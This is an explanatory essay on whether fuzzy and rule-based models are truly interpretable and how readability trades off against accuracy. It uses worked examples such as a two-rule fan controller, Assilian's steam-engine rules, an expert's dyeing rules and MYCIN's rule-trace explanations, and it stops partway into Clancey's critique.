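# Transparency and accuracy in fuzzy and rule-based models

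## How a fuzzy rule system works and why it is called transparent

A fuzzy rule-based system is a model made of IF–THEN rules whose words apply by degrees. The rule "IF the room is hot THEN run the fan fast" can apply fully, partly or not at all, and the system blends the conclusions of all the rules that apply to some degree into a single output. Lotfi Zadeh proposed fuzzy logic in 1965, and engineers have since used it in cement kilns, underground trains, cameras and washing machines. People call fuzzy systems transparent because a person can read their rules directly, without a second model to explain them.

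Experts write the rules in some fuzzy systems, and algorithms extract them from recorded data in others. These algorithms mostly aim for low prediction error, which doesn't ensure that anyone can follow the rules. Many learned systems have kept the IF–THEN form but lost most of the transparency that made it useful. Whether higher accuracy requires this loss is a harder question that takes some technical background to answer.

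### A fan with two rules

A crisp rule tests a condition that is either true or false. An example is "IF the temperature is at least 30 °C THEN set the fan to 90, ELSE set it to 40". Decision-tree learners build models from many such tests. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) lists two of these learners, CART and C4.5, among the most popular crisp rule-based algorithms. Crisp rules are easy to read, but their output can change abruptly at a threshold. When the room warms from 29.9 to 30 °C, the fan setting jumps from 40 to 90, although nobody in the room would notice the difference in temperature.

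Fuzzy rules put a slope where the threshold was. A fuzzy set is a set to which values belong by degrees, and its membership function is the curve that gives the degree, from 0 to 1, for each value. A common shape is a triangle with its feet at a and c and its peak at b:

μ(x) = (x − a)/(b − a) between a and b, (c − x)/(c − b) between b and c, and 0 elsewhere.

Take two fuzzy sets for room temperature. "Warm" peaks at 25 °C and "hot" at 35 °C, and each falls linearly to zero 10 degrees from its peak. The two words are linguistic terms, and the whole family of fuzzy sets that divides the range of one variable is its fuzzy partition. The rule base, which is the collection of rules, has two entries:

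- IF temperature is warm THEN fan speed is 40.
- IF temperature is hot THEN fan speed is 90.

A reading of 28 °C lies 3 degrees from the peak of "warm" and 7 degrees from the peak of "hot", so its memberships are 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 and 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. With only one condition per rule, these are also the firing strengths, the degrees to which the input satisfies each IF part. The output is the average of the two conclusions (in the jargon, consequents), weighted by firing strength:

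(0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90) / (0.7 + 0.3) = 28 + 27 = 55.

For any number of rules, the same formula is y = Σ wᵣfᵣ / Σ wᵣ, where wᵣ is the firing strength of rule r and fᵣ is its conclusion. Between 25 and 35 °C, the fan's speed now rises by 5 per degree, without a jump.

Most rules test more than one input, so the designer has to decide how AND combines them. Suppose a rule begins "IF temperature is warm AND humidity is high", and the temperature reading belongs to "warm" to degree 0.7 and the humidity reading to "high" to degree 0.6. Taking the minimum of the two memberships gives a firing strength of 0.6, while multiplying them gives 0.42. Both conventions are common, and a reader cannot tell from the rule's wording which one the program uses.

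The rules also don't show a side effect of the division in the formula. At 18 °C "warm" holds only to degree 0.3, but it is the only rule firing, so the output is (0.3 × 40)/0.3 = 40, the same as at 25 °C. Below 15 °C or above 45 °C no rule fires and the formula divides zero by zero, so the fan gets no command. Designers usually fix this at the hot end with a shoulder, which keeps "hot" at 1 for every temperature above 35 °C.

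Despite these complications, it is easy to see why the system is called transparent. Someone new to the fan can calculate the speed of 55 by hand and see that the warm rule contributed 28 and the hot rule 27. A technician who wants more air on mild days can raise the warm rule's speed from 40 to 50, and can work out beforehand that the speed at 28 °C will rise to 62 and that nothing above 35 °C will change. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar write in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems* that experts can also check learned rules against what they already know, find contradictions and add their own rules.

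They also point out that a fuzzy system holds its knowledge at two levels, as sentences and as the curves beneath them, and that the link between a word and its curve is in principle arbitrary, so long as the same word always goes with the same curve. If someone swapped "warm" and "hot" throughout the fan's program, every temperature would still produce the same speed. The meanings of the words matter to the reader but play no part in the calculation.

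### Mamdani, TSK and approximate systems

The conclusions of the fan's rules are numbers. Other designs use words or equations for the conclusions, or drop the shared words in the IF part, and these choices largely determine what a reader can learn from the rules.

Mamdani systems are named after Ebrahim Mamdani, who first applied fuzzy rules to a control problem. Their conclusions are linguistic terms, as in "IF temperature is warm THEN fan speed is moderate", so the output words need fuzzy sets too. Let "moderate" be a triangle from 20 to 60 with its peak at 40, and "fast" a triangle from 70 to 110 with its peak at 90. The system cuts off each triangle at the height of its rule's firing strength, overlays the clipped shapes (keeping the higher one at each point) and takes the centroid, where the combined shape would balance. At 28 °C the clipped triangles have areas of 18.2 and 10.2, and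 the centroid is at about 58. The answer differs from 55 because the area of a clipped triangle is not proportional to its height. The reader of a Mamdani system therefore gets complete sentences in one shared vocabulary, but can no longer work out the exact output from those sentences alone. Accuracy also suffers because the system computes every output from a few fixed shapes.

TSK systems, named after Takagi, Sugeno and Kang, have constants or equations as conclusions. The two-rule fan is the simplest kind, called zero-order. A first-order version might hold the rule "IF temperature is warm THEN fan speed = 40 + 3 × (temperature − 25)". Each rule is then a small linear model for its own region, and the firing strengths blend one model into the next, so a handful of rules can follow a curved relation closely. *Interpretability Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in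 Fuzzy Modeling*, a 2003 overview by Casillas, Cordón and colleagues, argues that the equations make it harder for people to understand what each rule recommends, and it favors constants. A single number is easier to take in than a polynomial, but if every rule has its own number, the rules no longer share a common set of words for the output.

Fitting creates a second difficulty with TSK rules. At 28 °C the conclusions 40 and 90 average to 55, but so do −20 and 230, because 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 230 = 55. An algorithm that uses only the error of the blended output cannot distinguish the sensible pair from the other at that temperature. For this small fan, readings at other temperatures would show which pair is right. In a large system with many overlapping sets, rules can still compensate for each other, so that no single rule describes what happens in its own region. Casillas and colleagues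 collected remedies that include limits on the coefficients, a separate penalty for each rule's local error, and less overlap between neighbouring sets.

Approximate systems drop the shared vocabulary. Every rule has its own unnamed fuzzy sets. One rule might use a triangle that peaks at 24.3 °C and another a triangle that peaks at 26.1 °C, with neither labelled "warm". This helps the fit because a designer or an algorithm can move one curve in one rule without changing the rest, whereas moving "hot" in a Mamdani system changes every rule that contains the word. A reader can still print all the curves but, without shared words, has to learn each condition in each rule separately.

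*Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between rules that end in words and rules that end in equations. The task was to estimate the angle through which a drone should turn to face a vehicle on the ground. The inputs were three measurements of the box that an object detector draws around the vehicle in the camera image: horizontal position, area and height-to-width ratio. Each input has three terms, which gives 27 rules, with IF parts such as "left, near and tall". In the Mamdani version, each rule ends in one of five terms, from "sharp left" to "sharp right". In the TSK version, each rule ends in a linear equation with four coefficients, 108 in all. The researchers used 6,169 images with measured angles and averaged their results over five random splits, training on 70% of the images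 and testing on the rest. They also ran ordinary statistical models on the same three inputs.

| Model | Mean error | Largest error | Within 1° | Turn matches side of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamdani | 4.04° | 9.33° | 17.3% | 91.2% |
| First-order TSK | 0.14° | 1.25° | 99.7% | 90.3% |
| Linear regression | 0.67° | 5.44° | 78.3% | 90.1% |
| Random forest | 0.12° | 1.40° | 99.6% | 90.2% |

The Mamdani system's mean error is almost thirty times that of the TSK system, mostly for reasons other than its use of words in the conclusions. Nobody fitted the Mamdani rules to the data. A fixed procedure assigned their conclusions, and the five output sets are evenly spaced across the range of training angles. Least squares chose all 108 coefficients of the TSK system. Plain linear regression, with four coefficients and no rules, reduced the error to 0.67°, so fitting probably accounts for much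 of the difference. The two systems also use the same labels in their IF parts but not exactly the same curves, and they define AND differently (minimum for Mamdani, product for TSK). A fair test of how much accuracy is lost by using words would tune both systems.

The last column shows that the Mamdani system was slightly better than the others at turning towards the side of the image where the vehicle was, which is what its rules describe. Its errors were in the size of the turn. Ahmari and colleagues describe the TSK system as preserving interpretability in its IF parts. This is fair, since the 27 conditions are familiar, but each is followed by four fitted numbers, and a reader would struggle to predict a turn from the rules.

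### Transparent is not the same as interpretable

A model is transparent if its parts can be inspected, so a system with five thousand rules is as transparent as the fan system. Interpretability also depends on the reader, because it is the degree to which an intended reader can follow the model and predict what it will do. Alonso and colleagues similarly call interpretability a quality of the model that refers to something the user does, and they say plainly that using fuzzy logic does not guarantee it. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, go further and compare TSK systems built purely for performance to black boxes, models whose workings a user cannot follow. The comparison is loose, since one can still print every parameter of a TSK system, but it is about right in that the printout would do little to help a reader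 follow the model.

Researchers distinguish structural interpretability, which depends on the number of rules, conditions, variables and fuzzy sets, from semantic interpretability, which depends on whether the fuzzy sets still match the ordinary meaning of their labels. A model can have either one without the other. Suppose an algorithm moved the peak of "hot" to 12 °C. The fan would still have two rules with one condition each, but anyone who relied on the word "hot" would be wrong about what the fan does. Conversely, a rule base with six hundred rules is too large for anyone to hold in mind, even if every fuzzy set matches its label.

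Alonso and colleagues collect the conditions that authors have proposed for keeping a system readable, working up from single curves to whole rule bases:

- A fuzzy set should have at least one value that belongs to it completely, and no dip in the middle. If 24 °C and 28 °C are both warm, 26 °C must be at least as warm as the less warm of the two.
- A partition should have few sets (nine at the very most, and three to five as a rule) in their natural order, so that "low" comes before "medium". The sets should be distinguishable, which means clearly separated from each other, yet every value should belong reasonably well to at least one of them.
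- A rule should have few conditions.
- A rule base should have few rules, few of them should fire at once, and each should dominate its own region.

Some of these conditions conflict. Moving two sets apart makes them easier to distinguish but leaves the values between them poorly covered. A common compromise is to make neighbouring sets cross where both memberships are 0.5, as "warm" and "hot" do at 30 °C.

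Structural interpretability is by far the easier of the two to measure, because anyone can count rules. Whether a curve fits the word attached to it depends on the reader and the setting, and Alonso and colleagues found that most published indexes of interpretability deal only with structure. A claim that a method "improves interpretability" often means that it produced fewer rules, which may not show whether the words still fit their curves. Khaled and colleagues still use the same two headings in 2026, with rule counts and rule lengths under one, and distinguishability, coverage and consistency under the other.

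### Why readable rules can fit less well

With two rules, the fan can only hold one speed up to 25 °C, change speed in a straight line between 25 and 35 °C, and hold another speed above that. If the best fan speed rose steeply up to 28 °C and then levelled off, no choice of the two numbers in the rules would reproduce that curve. The designer could improve the fit by adding a third term, shifting the peaks or replacing the numbers with equations. But a third term gives the reader more to read, a shifted peak may no longer match the word it stands for, and an equation is harder to understand than a number.

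In a companion overview, *Accuracy Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Linguistic Fuzzy Modeling*, Casillas, Cordón and colleagues trace the problem to the rigid grid that shared words impose. The grid is equally fine everywhere, although the relation between inputs and output may be simple in one region and complicated in another. It also divides each variable separately, which works badly when the inputs depend on each other. Making the words finer can improve accuracy, but it adds rules. Mathematicians have proved that fuzzy systems are universal approximators, meaning they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. But those proofs don't limit the number of rules, so they don't guarantee a system that people can read.

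Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give the general form of the argument. They decline to define interpretability. Instead they assume that someone has judged each model in a large set H to be interpretable or not, and they write H_I for the subset that passed. If R(h) is the probability that model h errs on a new case, then

min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I.

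The best model in a collection is at least as good as the best model in any part of that collection. This inequality holds whatever "interpretable" means. Dziugaite and her co-authors work with yes-or-no classification, but the inequality requires only that H_I lies inside H, so it also applies to models that output fan speeds or turning angles.

This does not prove that readability reduces accuracy, though people often think it does. If some readable model is as accurate as the best unreadable one, restricting the choice to readable models loses no accuracy. Whether such a model exists depends on the problem.

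A learning algorithm picks a model that fits a limited sample, which is not necessarily the best model in its set. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split the error of a learned model into approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the set, and estimation error, which is the extra error from choosing based on a sample. Shrinking the set cannot lower the approximation error, but it may well lower the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to match the noise in the sample. When data are scarce, this reduction can exceed any increase in approximation error, and the readable model then predicts better than the unrestricted one. The reduction fades as data become plentiful, leaving only whatever approximation error the restriction added. Casillas and colleagues had already noted in the companion overview that constraints on the shape of membership functions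 reduce the risk of overfitting.

Requiring a readable model can also make the search harder, even when a readable model can be just as accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow an example from learning theory of logical formulas made of three AND-clauses joined by OR, which are short enough to read. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn a formula in that form. An algorithm can efficiently learn the same function if it is allowed to output a much longer formula, built from every combination of one element from each clause. So when an algorithm fails to find an accurate readable model, one may still exist.

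### Linguistic and precise modelling in 2003

Researchers in fuzzy modelling had been living with this tension for some time before anyone gave it such a general form. In 2003 Casillas and colleagues divided their field in two. Linguistic fuzzy modelling puts interpretability first and mostly uses Mamdani systems. Precise fuzzy modelling puts accuracy first and mostly uses TSK or approximate systems. They regarded the two aims as contradictory, citing Zadeh's principle of incompatibility between precision and significance in complex systems, and they sorted the research into four lines of work:

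- Linguistic models made easier to read, for instance by dropping input variables or merging rules.
- Linguistic models made more accurate, by adjusting the curves, giving rules different weights, or adding modifiers such as "very", which squares a membership and so turns 0.7 into 0.49.
- Precise models made easier to read, by discarding rules that add little and merging fuzzy sets that nearly coincide.
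- Precise models made more accurate still.

They expected the best balance to come from making linguistic models more accurate or making precise models more readable. They were critical of refining precise models for accuracy alone, which they thought came close to black-box modelling and gave up the distinctive advantage of fuzzy models. They also observed that research over the previous two decades had mainly sought the greatest possible accuracy and had usually neglected interpretability.

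Alonso and colleagues date the shift slightly more precisely. They say that until about 1990, researchers built small systems from expert knowledge and assumed they would be readable. In the 1990s, researchers turned to learning from data and got accurate models with extremely complicated rules. After 2000, they tried to combine accuracy with readability. The number of papers on interpretability grew until 2009, then fell to its 2003 level by 2012.

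The four-way scheme is still a convenient way to group the approaches, but its labels, such as "good interpretability and good accuracy", are the reviewers' expectations and not measurements. "Contradictory" is also too strong a word for what the inequality above shows. Casillas and colleagues themselves report a counterexample, in which removing redundant rules gives the reader fewer rules to read and can also improve the model's accuracy on new data.

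## A steam engine and a dyeing process: rules written by experts

The early researchers who assumed that people could read their fuzzy systems had some reason to, because the systems were small and the first reader of the rules was often the person who wrote them. Two hand-written rule bases, one for a steam engine and one for dyeing polyester, are easy to read and short enough to check rule by rule, though the dyeing rules don't behave quite as a reader would expect.

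### Describing systems in words

Zadeh (1973), in *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*, argued that precise quantitative methods do not suit systems in which people play the main part. Economists and planners had borrowed their methods from the study of machines, and Zadeh doubted that they could learn much about an economy or a city this way. He based this on what he called the principle of incompatibility, which holds that as a system becomes more complex, it becomes harder to make statements about it that are both precise and significant. Beyond some threshold, precision and significance become almost mutually exclusive.

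Zadeh stated the principle informally and did not try to prove it. Later authors cited it when discussing the conflict between accuracy and readability in fuzzy models, which is a somewhat different matter. Zadeh was comparing simple systems with complex ones, whereas a modeller choosing between ten readable rules and a thousand unreadable ones is choosing between descriptions of the same system.

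He proposed instead to describe systems in words and to define the words exactly. A linguistic variable takes words or phrases as its values, so a person's height might be "tall", "not tall" or "very tall". Each basic word stands for a fuzzy set, and fixed operations define the longer phrases. "Not" subtracts the degree of membership from 1, and "very" squares it. If a room at 28 °C is hot to degree 0.3, it is very hot to degree 0.09 and not very hot to degree 0.91. Anyone who knows the membership curve for "hot" can work out the curves for all the phrases built on it.

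Zadeh expected fuzzy rules to be used mainly in fields such as economics, psychology and medicine, but their first trial on real equipment was with a small steam engine in a college laboratory.

### The steam engine

Assilian gives the fullest account of that trial in his University of London doctoral thesis, *Artificial intelligence in the control of real dynamic systems*. He worked with Mamdani at Queen Mary College, and he originally wanted a machine to learn how to run the engine. Gaines and Shaw (1985), in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*, recall that the machine did not learn from scratch, at least not before the engine ran out of water. Assilian concluded that the real obstacle was that the operator had no way to instruct the machine in words. He and Mamdani therefore decided to give the learner a starting strategy as verbal rules, which they translated into calculations with Zadeh's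 fuzzy sets.

The controller's four inputs were the error in boiler pressure, the error in engine speed, and the change in each error. Every ten seconds it could adjust the heat by up to seven steps in either direction and the throttle by up to two. The linguistic terms ran from "negative big" through zero to "positive big".

Assilian acted as the operator himself. He divided the engine's possible states into areas and wrote down what he would do in each, which gave 11 rules for the heater and 11 for the throttle. The heater rules used only the pressure and the throttle rules only the speed. In plain words, one heater rule is to increase the heat a lot if the pressure is far below its target and the gap is not closing quickly.

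The controller's decisions are easy to follow by hand. Suppose that the pressure error is −4 on a scale from −6 to +6 and that its change is −1, so the gap is closing slowly. In Assilian's tables, −4 belongs to "negative big" to degree 0.4 and to "negative medium" to degree 1, and a change of −1 belongs to "negative small" to degree 0.9. The rule above, whose conclusion is a big increase in heat, then fires to degree 0.4. Another rule, for pressure well below target with the gap closing slowly, fires to degree 0.9, and its conclusion is a medium increase. A third rule fires to degree 0.1 and makes no difference. The controller clips the output sets at these heights and overlays them, as in the Mamdani version of the fan, but it then takes the highest point of the combined shape instead of the centroid. That point lies at +4, so the heat goes up by four steps.

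The controller takes the highest point, so usually only one rule determines each action. Assilian printed a chart that gives the number of the rule that determined the heater's action for every combination of pressure error and change, with an X where more than one rule did.

In the first runs, the pressure rose well to its target but then fluctuated around it. A monitoring program had recorded which rules contributed to each action, and Assilian used this record to trace the problem to three heater rules. One of them left the heat unchanged whenever the pressure was close to its target and changing only slightly, even if it was drifting away. He narrowed that rule, made the other two respond more strongly and added four new ones. He also deleted two throttle rules that sometimes kept the speed from settling on its target. After this single round of changes, he had 15 heater rules and 9 throttle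 rules, and he considered the pressure and speed responses very satisfactory.

Assilian changed the rules and left the definitions of the words as they were. He thought people were unlikely to argue much over the meaning of "positive big" on a 14-point scale. He also pointed out that redefining a word affects every rule that contains it, so one correction can lead to many others. Many later methods do the opposite, keeping the rules fixed and adjusting the curves that define the words.

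He then tried a more ambitious policy, with 17 heater rules and 13 throttle rules, that held the throttle back until pressure had built up, as a driver does when starting a steam train. The speed followed the new policy as he intended. He had also expected the pressure to rise faster, but it didn't, because the old rules already ran the heater at full power. So even someone who can predict exactly what a controller will do may be wrong about how the engine will respond.

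Assilian reports that the fuzzy rules controlled the engine about as well as a conventional digital controller he had designed from a mathematical model of the engine. Gaines and Shaw write that the rules compared favourably with a carefully tuned PID controller, a standard type that responds to the size of the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Mamdani and Assilian (1999) call the strategy "far better than expected" in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a 1975 paper later reprinted. When they let the machine continue learning from the verbal rules, according to Gaines and Shaw, it learned only less effective strategies.

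These results come from one laboratory engine and a handful of typical runs. They are good evidence that a couple of dozen hand-written rules can control a real machine, but much weaker evidence that the rules are readable in general, because only Assilian had to read them.

In autumn 1975 Carter and Hague of the British Steel Corporation tried fuzzy rules at a plant in north-east England that prepares iron ore for smelting. They wanted to keep the permeability of the ore mix steady by adding water. Their results appear in *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning*, the workshop proceedings edited by Mamdani and Gaines (1976). Compared with manual control, the fuzzy rules reduced the standard deviation of permeability by 40% in one trial and by 23% in another. The second figure rose to 38% after a simple rescaling. The plant's existing controller typically achieved reductions of 20% to 40%, so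 the two methods performed about equally well.

At the same workshop an engineer named Hammond worried that fuzzy controllers had no theory of stability and that people designed them by trial and error. Mamdani replied that the rules were common sense, so they could not cause runaway instability, and that tuning could cure oscillation. His reply is an early case of using readability as a reason to trust a system. The argument is weaker because common sense had not caught the faulty heater rule before the first run.

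### Eight rules for dyeing polyester

Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, reproduces an even smaller model, from the textile industry. It predicts the colour yield of polyester dyed at high temperature from the temperature, the time and the concentration of dye. A human expert supplied these eight rules, where "any" means that the rule does not mention the time:

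| Rule | Temperature | Time | Concentration | Colour yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low | very low |
| 2 | medium | any | high | high |
| 3 | high | any | low | medium |
| 4 | low | high | low | very low |
| 5 | high | any | high | very high |
| 6 | medium | low | high | medium |
| 7 | medium | high | high | high |
| 8 | low | low | high | low |

A reader can see from this table, without running the model, that yield rises with temperature and concentration, and that more time does not help when both are low. If these are the only words in use, the table also has gaps, because no rule covers low temperature with a long time and a high concentration, or medium temperature with a low concentration. Hüllermeier remarks that writing a complete and consistent set of rules is demanding even for a willing expert, and that the number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs.

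Rules 2 and 6 also conflict at medium temperature, with a short time and a high concentration, where rule 2 gives a high yield and rule 6 a medium one. A person would probably read rule 6 as an exception to rule 2, but the averaging formula used for the fan combines the two. Suppose "medium" stands for a yield of 50 and "high" for 70, and the case fits all the conditions completely. Both rules then fire to degree 1, and the output is (70 + 50)/2 = 60. With a long time, rules 2 and 7 fire instead, and the output is 70. Someone who had read rules 6 and 7 would expect the extra time to add 20 to the yield, but in the model it adds only 10. Deleting rule 2 would restore the difference of 20.

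Even with eight rules from an expert, the calculation can depart from the natural reading of the rules. It also depends on choices that the rules leave out. Hüllermeier lists a curve for every word, a definition of AND and of THEN, an inference procedure such as Mamdani's or TSK's, and a method for turning the fuzzy result into a number. These choices interact in complicated ways, which makes the system hard to tune by hand. In the dyeing project, researchers kept the expert's rules and fitted the numerical part to data. Hüllermeier regards this as a useful compromise when data are scarce, although a mistake in the rules can keep the algorithm from finding the best model.

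### Why the rules seemed to explain themselves

The case for calling such systems inherently explainable rests on four premises:

1. An expert wrote the rules, so they match what at least one person has in mind.
2. The inputs are few, so the rules are few and short.
3. The writer and the reader use the words in the same sense, and the curves fit that sense.
4. Anyone can trace an output back to the rules that fired.

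If all four conditions hold, a reader can probably follow the model and predict what it will do. Learning the rules from data affects each condition differently.

A model is no longer the expert's work once an algorithm writes the rules, although it partly remains so if the algorithm only fits the numbers, as in the dyeing project. The number of inputs usually grows too, because people often turn to data when there are too many variables for an expert to handle. With three words per input, a complete grid has 27 rules for three inputs and 59,049 for ten. In principle, an algorithm can keep the number of inputs small by ignoring most of the variables.

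Shared meaning is easier to lose. An algorithm that minimises prediction error may move "hot" away from hot temperatures, so the words stay meaningful only if the designer adds a constraint to prevent this. Tracing is the easiest to keep, because a computer can always list the rules that fired. But the list explains little if it is long or if the reader does not know what its words have come to mean.

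The system reached the yield of 60 by averaging the conclusions of two rules, 70 and 50, which fired equally. This explains the number completely, but it is arithmetic rather than an IF–THEN sentence. It would be wrong to explain the yield by saying that the temperature is medium and the concentration high, because no rule with those conditions concludes 60. How to explain the outputs of rule-based fuzzy systems has since become a research topic, and *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems* (Mendel and Bonissone, 2021) is devoted to it.

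Gaines and Shaw had already linked explanation to the way a system combines evidence. They admired expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program with hand-written rules, because a user could ask "why?" and see the rules behind a conclusion. They thought fuzzy logic offered a simple way to answer that question, while logics that add up evidence, such as probabilistic ones, did not. Their argument applies to Assilian's controller, where one rule usually determines the output, but not to systems that average their rules, including the fan and every TSK system.

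### The myth of interpretability

Eyke Hüllermeier, a computer scientist at Paderborn University, challenged the claim of transparency most directly, under the heading "the myth of interpretability". He is convinced that fuzzy models constructed from data by algorithms are no more interpretable than other types of model, and often less, though he does not deny that fuzzy logic can help people build interpretable models. He adds that researchers tend to assume rules are easier to understand than formulas, partly because nobody has an objective way to measure interpretability.

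One of his reasons is that, although a single rule may be clear, an accurate model typically needs many rules, and they interact. Rule weights and elaborate schemes for combining outputs make the model even harder to understand. He acknowledges that other models have the same problem, and that decision trees, which people often praise as readable, can grow to hundreds of nodes in real applications.

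Hüllermeier attributes much of the growth in size to the flat structure of rule bases. Each rule covers only a small box in the input space, so a relation that spans the whole space needs many rules. Nesting can reduce the number. If a function f(x, y, z) can be written as g(x, h(y, z)), two rule bases with two inputs each can replace one with three. With three words per variable, that takes 18 rules instead of 27. But the reader then has to make sense of h, an intermediate quantity that may have no familiar name, and he warns that nesting may reduce interpretability further.

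His next reason is that when an algorithm shapes the fuzzy sets, it's unclear whether anyone can attach meaningful labels to them, let alone labels that different users would understand in the same way. The sets depend on a random sample, a few outliers can shift them considerably, and the algorithm chooses them to predict accurately. He also complains that authors rarely discuss how they would present a model to its user. Showing the curves may overload the user with technical detail, while showing only the words assumes that the words fit.

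Hüllermeier then says that the expert's role has changed. In the older approach, the expert produced the model, so it was naturally close to what she already had in mind, and it usually had only a few inputs. In the data-driven approach, she is the model's consumer and has to make sense of something she did not write. This is probably his most important point, because it explains why the early successes transfer so poorly to data-driven models. Assilian could repair his controller quickly because he knew what each rule was for. Someone who receives the same 24 rules from an algorithm can trace them equally well, but can't work out what each rule was meant to do, because no one wrote them with a purpose in mind.

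The criticism has limits too. Hüllermeier argues from the structure of the models and reports no tests with readers, so his claim that learned fuzzy models are no more interpretable than others is as untested as the claim he attacks. He also had an alternative to recommend. A longer version from 2015, *From knowledge-based to data-driven fuzzy modeling*, advocates fuzzy pattern trees, which combine inputs step by step in a hierarchy of simple functions. His reasons apply to learned models in general only if nobody limits their size or protects the meaning of their words.

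### A defence with conditions

Defenders of fuzzy systems reply that designers can impose such limits. Hagras, in *Towards Human Understandable Explainable AI*, argues that rules with linguistic terms suit people who are not AI experts better than the alternatives. One such rule, from bank lending, is that if income is high, the applicant owns a home and the time at the address is high, then the applicant is a good customer. An analyst can read this rule, check it against experience and add rules for situations the data do not cover. Hagras also prefers a set of rules to a single rule that explains one decision, because people usually weigh reasons for and against.

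He concedes that fuzzy systems with many inputs can produce long rules and huge rule bases, which turns them into black boxes. He proposes searching for compact rule bases with evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate models by repeated variation and selection. In the work he cites, these algorithms kept each rule to between three and six conditions, even for systems with thousands of inputs, and the resulting models were much more accurate than C4.5 decision trees.

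The small rule bases have a drawback that Hagras mentions only briefly. They leave parts of the input space uncovered, so the system classifies some cases by their similarity to rules whose conditions they do not meet. To understand why the system classified such a case as it did, the user has to understand the similarity measure as well as the rules.

Hagras recommends representing the meaning of words with type-2 fuzzy sets, in which a membership is a range instead of a single number. If experts at three banks draw different curves for "low income", a type-2 set can contain all three, so that an income of $150,000 is low to a degree between 0.3 and 0.5. This is a sensible way to record the experts' disagreement, but it doesn't resolve it, and the reader has to interpret a band instead of a line. Hagras thinks lay users can manage with a simplified picture, in which everyone agrees that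 incomes below $80,000 are low and the label gradually stops applying by $180,000.

Hagras restated his case in 2023 in *Towards True Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Real World*, where he reserves "true" explainable AI for models that people can read and correct directly, as opposed to black boxes explained by a second model. One of his examples is a fuzzy system that predicts the location of enhancers, stretches of DNA that control the activity of genes. Its rules combine at most three chemical marks, each at a low, medium or high level, and he reports accuracy close to that of opaque models. If so, this is a learned model that keeps its rules short and still gives biologists something to investigate. But Hagras also writes that readable rules let users fully trust a model, which is too strong, because a person can read a rule and still fail to notice that it is wrong.

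Other defenders claim less. Alonso and colleagues treat interpretability as something designers must secure through constraints. In *How to Build Self-Explaining Fuzzy Systems*, Stepin, Suffian and colleagues (2024) write that explanations are worse when the linguistic terms are not grounded in meaning. They automatically generate explanations from fuzzy classifiers, including counterfactual explanations, which concern outputs the model did not give. For the dyeing model, one might be that the yield would have been high if the time had been long. This helps a dyer only if "long" means about the same in the model as it does to the dyer.

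On this point the defenders and Hüllermeier largely agree. He objects to calling models interpretable when nobody has constrained them, and the defenders propose constraints. The remaining dispute is over how often a learned model can satisfy those constraints and still predict well. Authors still apply different standards, as Khaled and colleagues and Ahmari and colleagues did in 2026.

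## MYCIN and XCON: hand-written rules in large numbers

The steam-engine controller never had more than 30 rules, and the dyeing model had eight. Two larger expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from specialists, show what happens when people write rules by the hundred. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. XCON, originally called R1, worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation. No algorithm fitted either system to data, and both use crisp conditions, so neither learning nor badly placed curves can explain any difficulty people had in following them.

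### How MYCIN produced its explanations

Under MYCIN's rule 9, a negative Gram stain and a spherical shape are strongly suggestive evidence, rated 0.8, that an organism is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues define in *Methods for Generating Explanations* as the strength of belief in the conclusion if the conditions definitely held. The program keeps a separate number for how certain the conditions are. Neither number is a degree of membership. A room at 28 °C is warm to degree 0.7 even when nobody doubts the temperature, whereas an organism either is *Neisseria* or isn't, and the 0.8 measures the strength of the evidence.

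MYCIN works backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it collects the rules whose conclusions concern identity and checks their conditions in turn. If the truth of a condition has not been established, establishing it becomes a new goal, which MYCIN pursues by trying further rules or asking the doctor.

During a consultation, MYCIN builds a tree of its goals, the rules it tried and the answers it received. The doctor can use the command WHY to move up the tree from a question to the rule that needs the answer and the goal that rule serves, or HOW to move down from a conclusion to the rules or answers behind it. The program can print any rule in English because all the rules are built from a library of 60 basic functions, each with its own sentence template.

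In one consultation the program asked whether the patient was a compromised host, meaning someone whose defences against infection are down. The doctor typed WHY three times before answering, and the program printed three rules, one after another:

- If the patient is not a compromised host, the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed (rule 343).
- If the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids (rule 395).
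- If the patient is receiving corticosteroids, the organisms causing the infection might be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1) (rule 543). The program added that it had already established the rule's other conditions, including that the infection was bacterial meningitis.

The doctor then answered no, which ruled out steroids without a separate question. If anyone later asked how the program had determined that the patient had not received steroids, it would cite rule 395 and the number of the question. In another consultation, the program replied "You said so" when a doctor used HOW to ask about an organism's Gram stain.

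This is tracing of a high standard, and many later systems offer less. However, Scott and her co-authors wrote that printing the rules is enough of an explanation provided that the rules adequately show why the program acted as it did. William Clancey, one of the co-authors, later found that the rules often don't show this.

### What the rules left out

Clancey built the program GUIDON to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. He expected routine engineering and was surprised by how little the existing explanations could help a student. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, he sorts the missing knowledge into three kinds. Support is the reason a rule is correct. Strategy is the plan that determines what to consider first. Structure is the set of categories the plan relies on, such as common and unusual causes of a disease.

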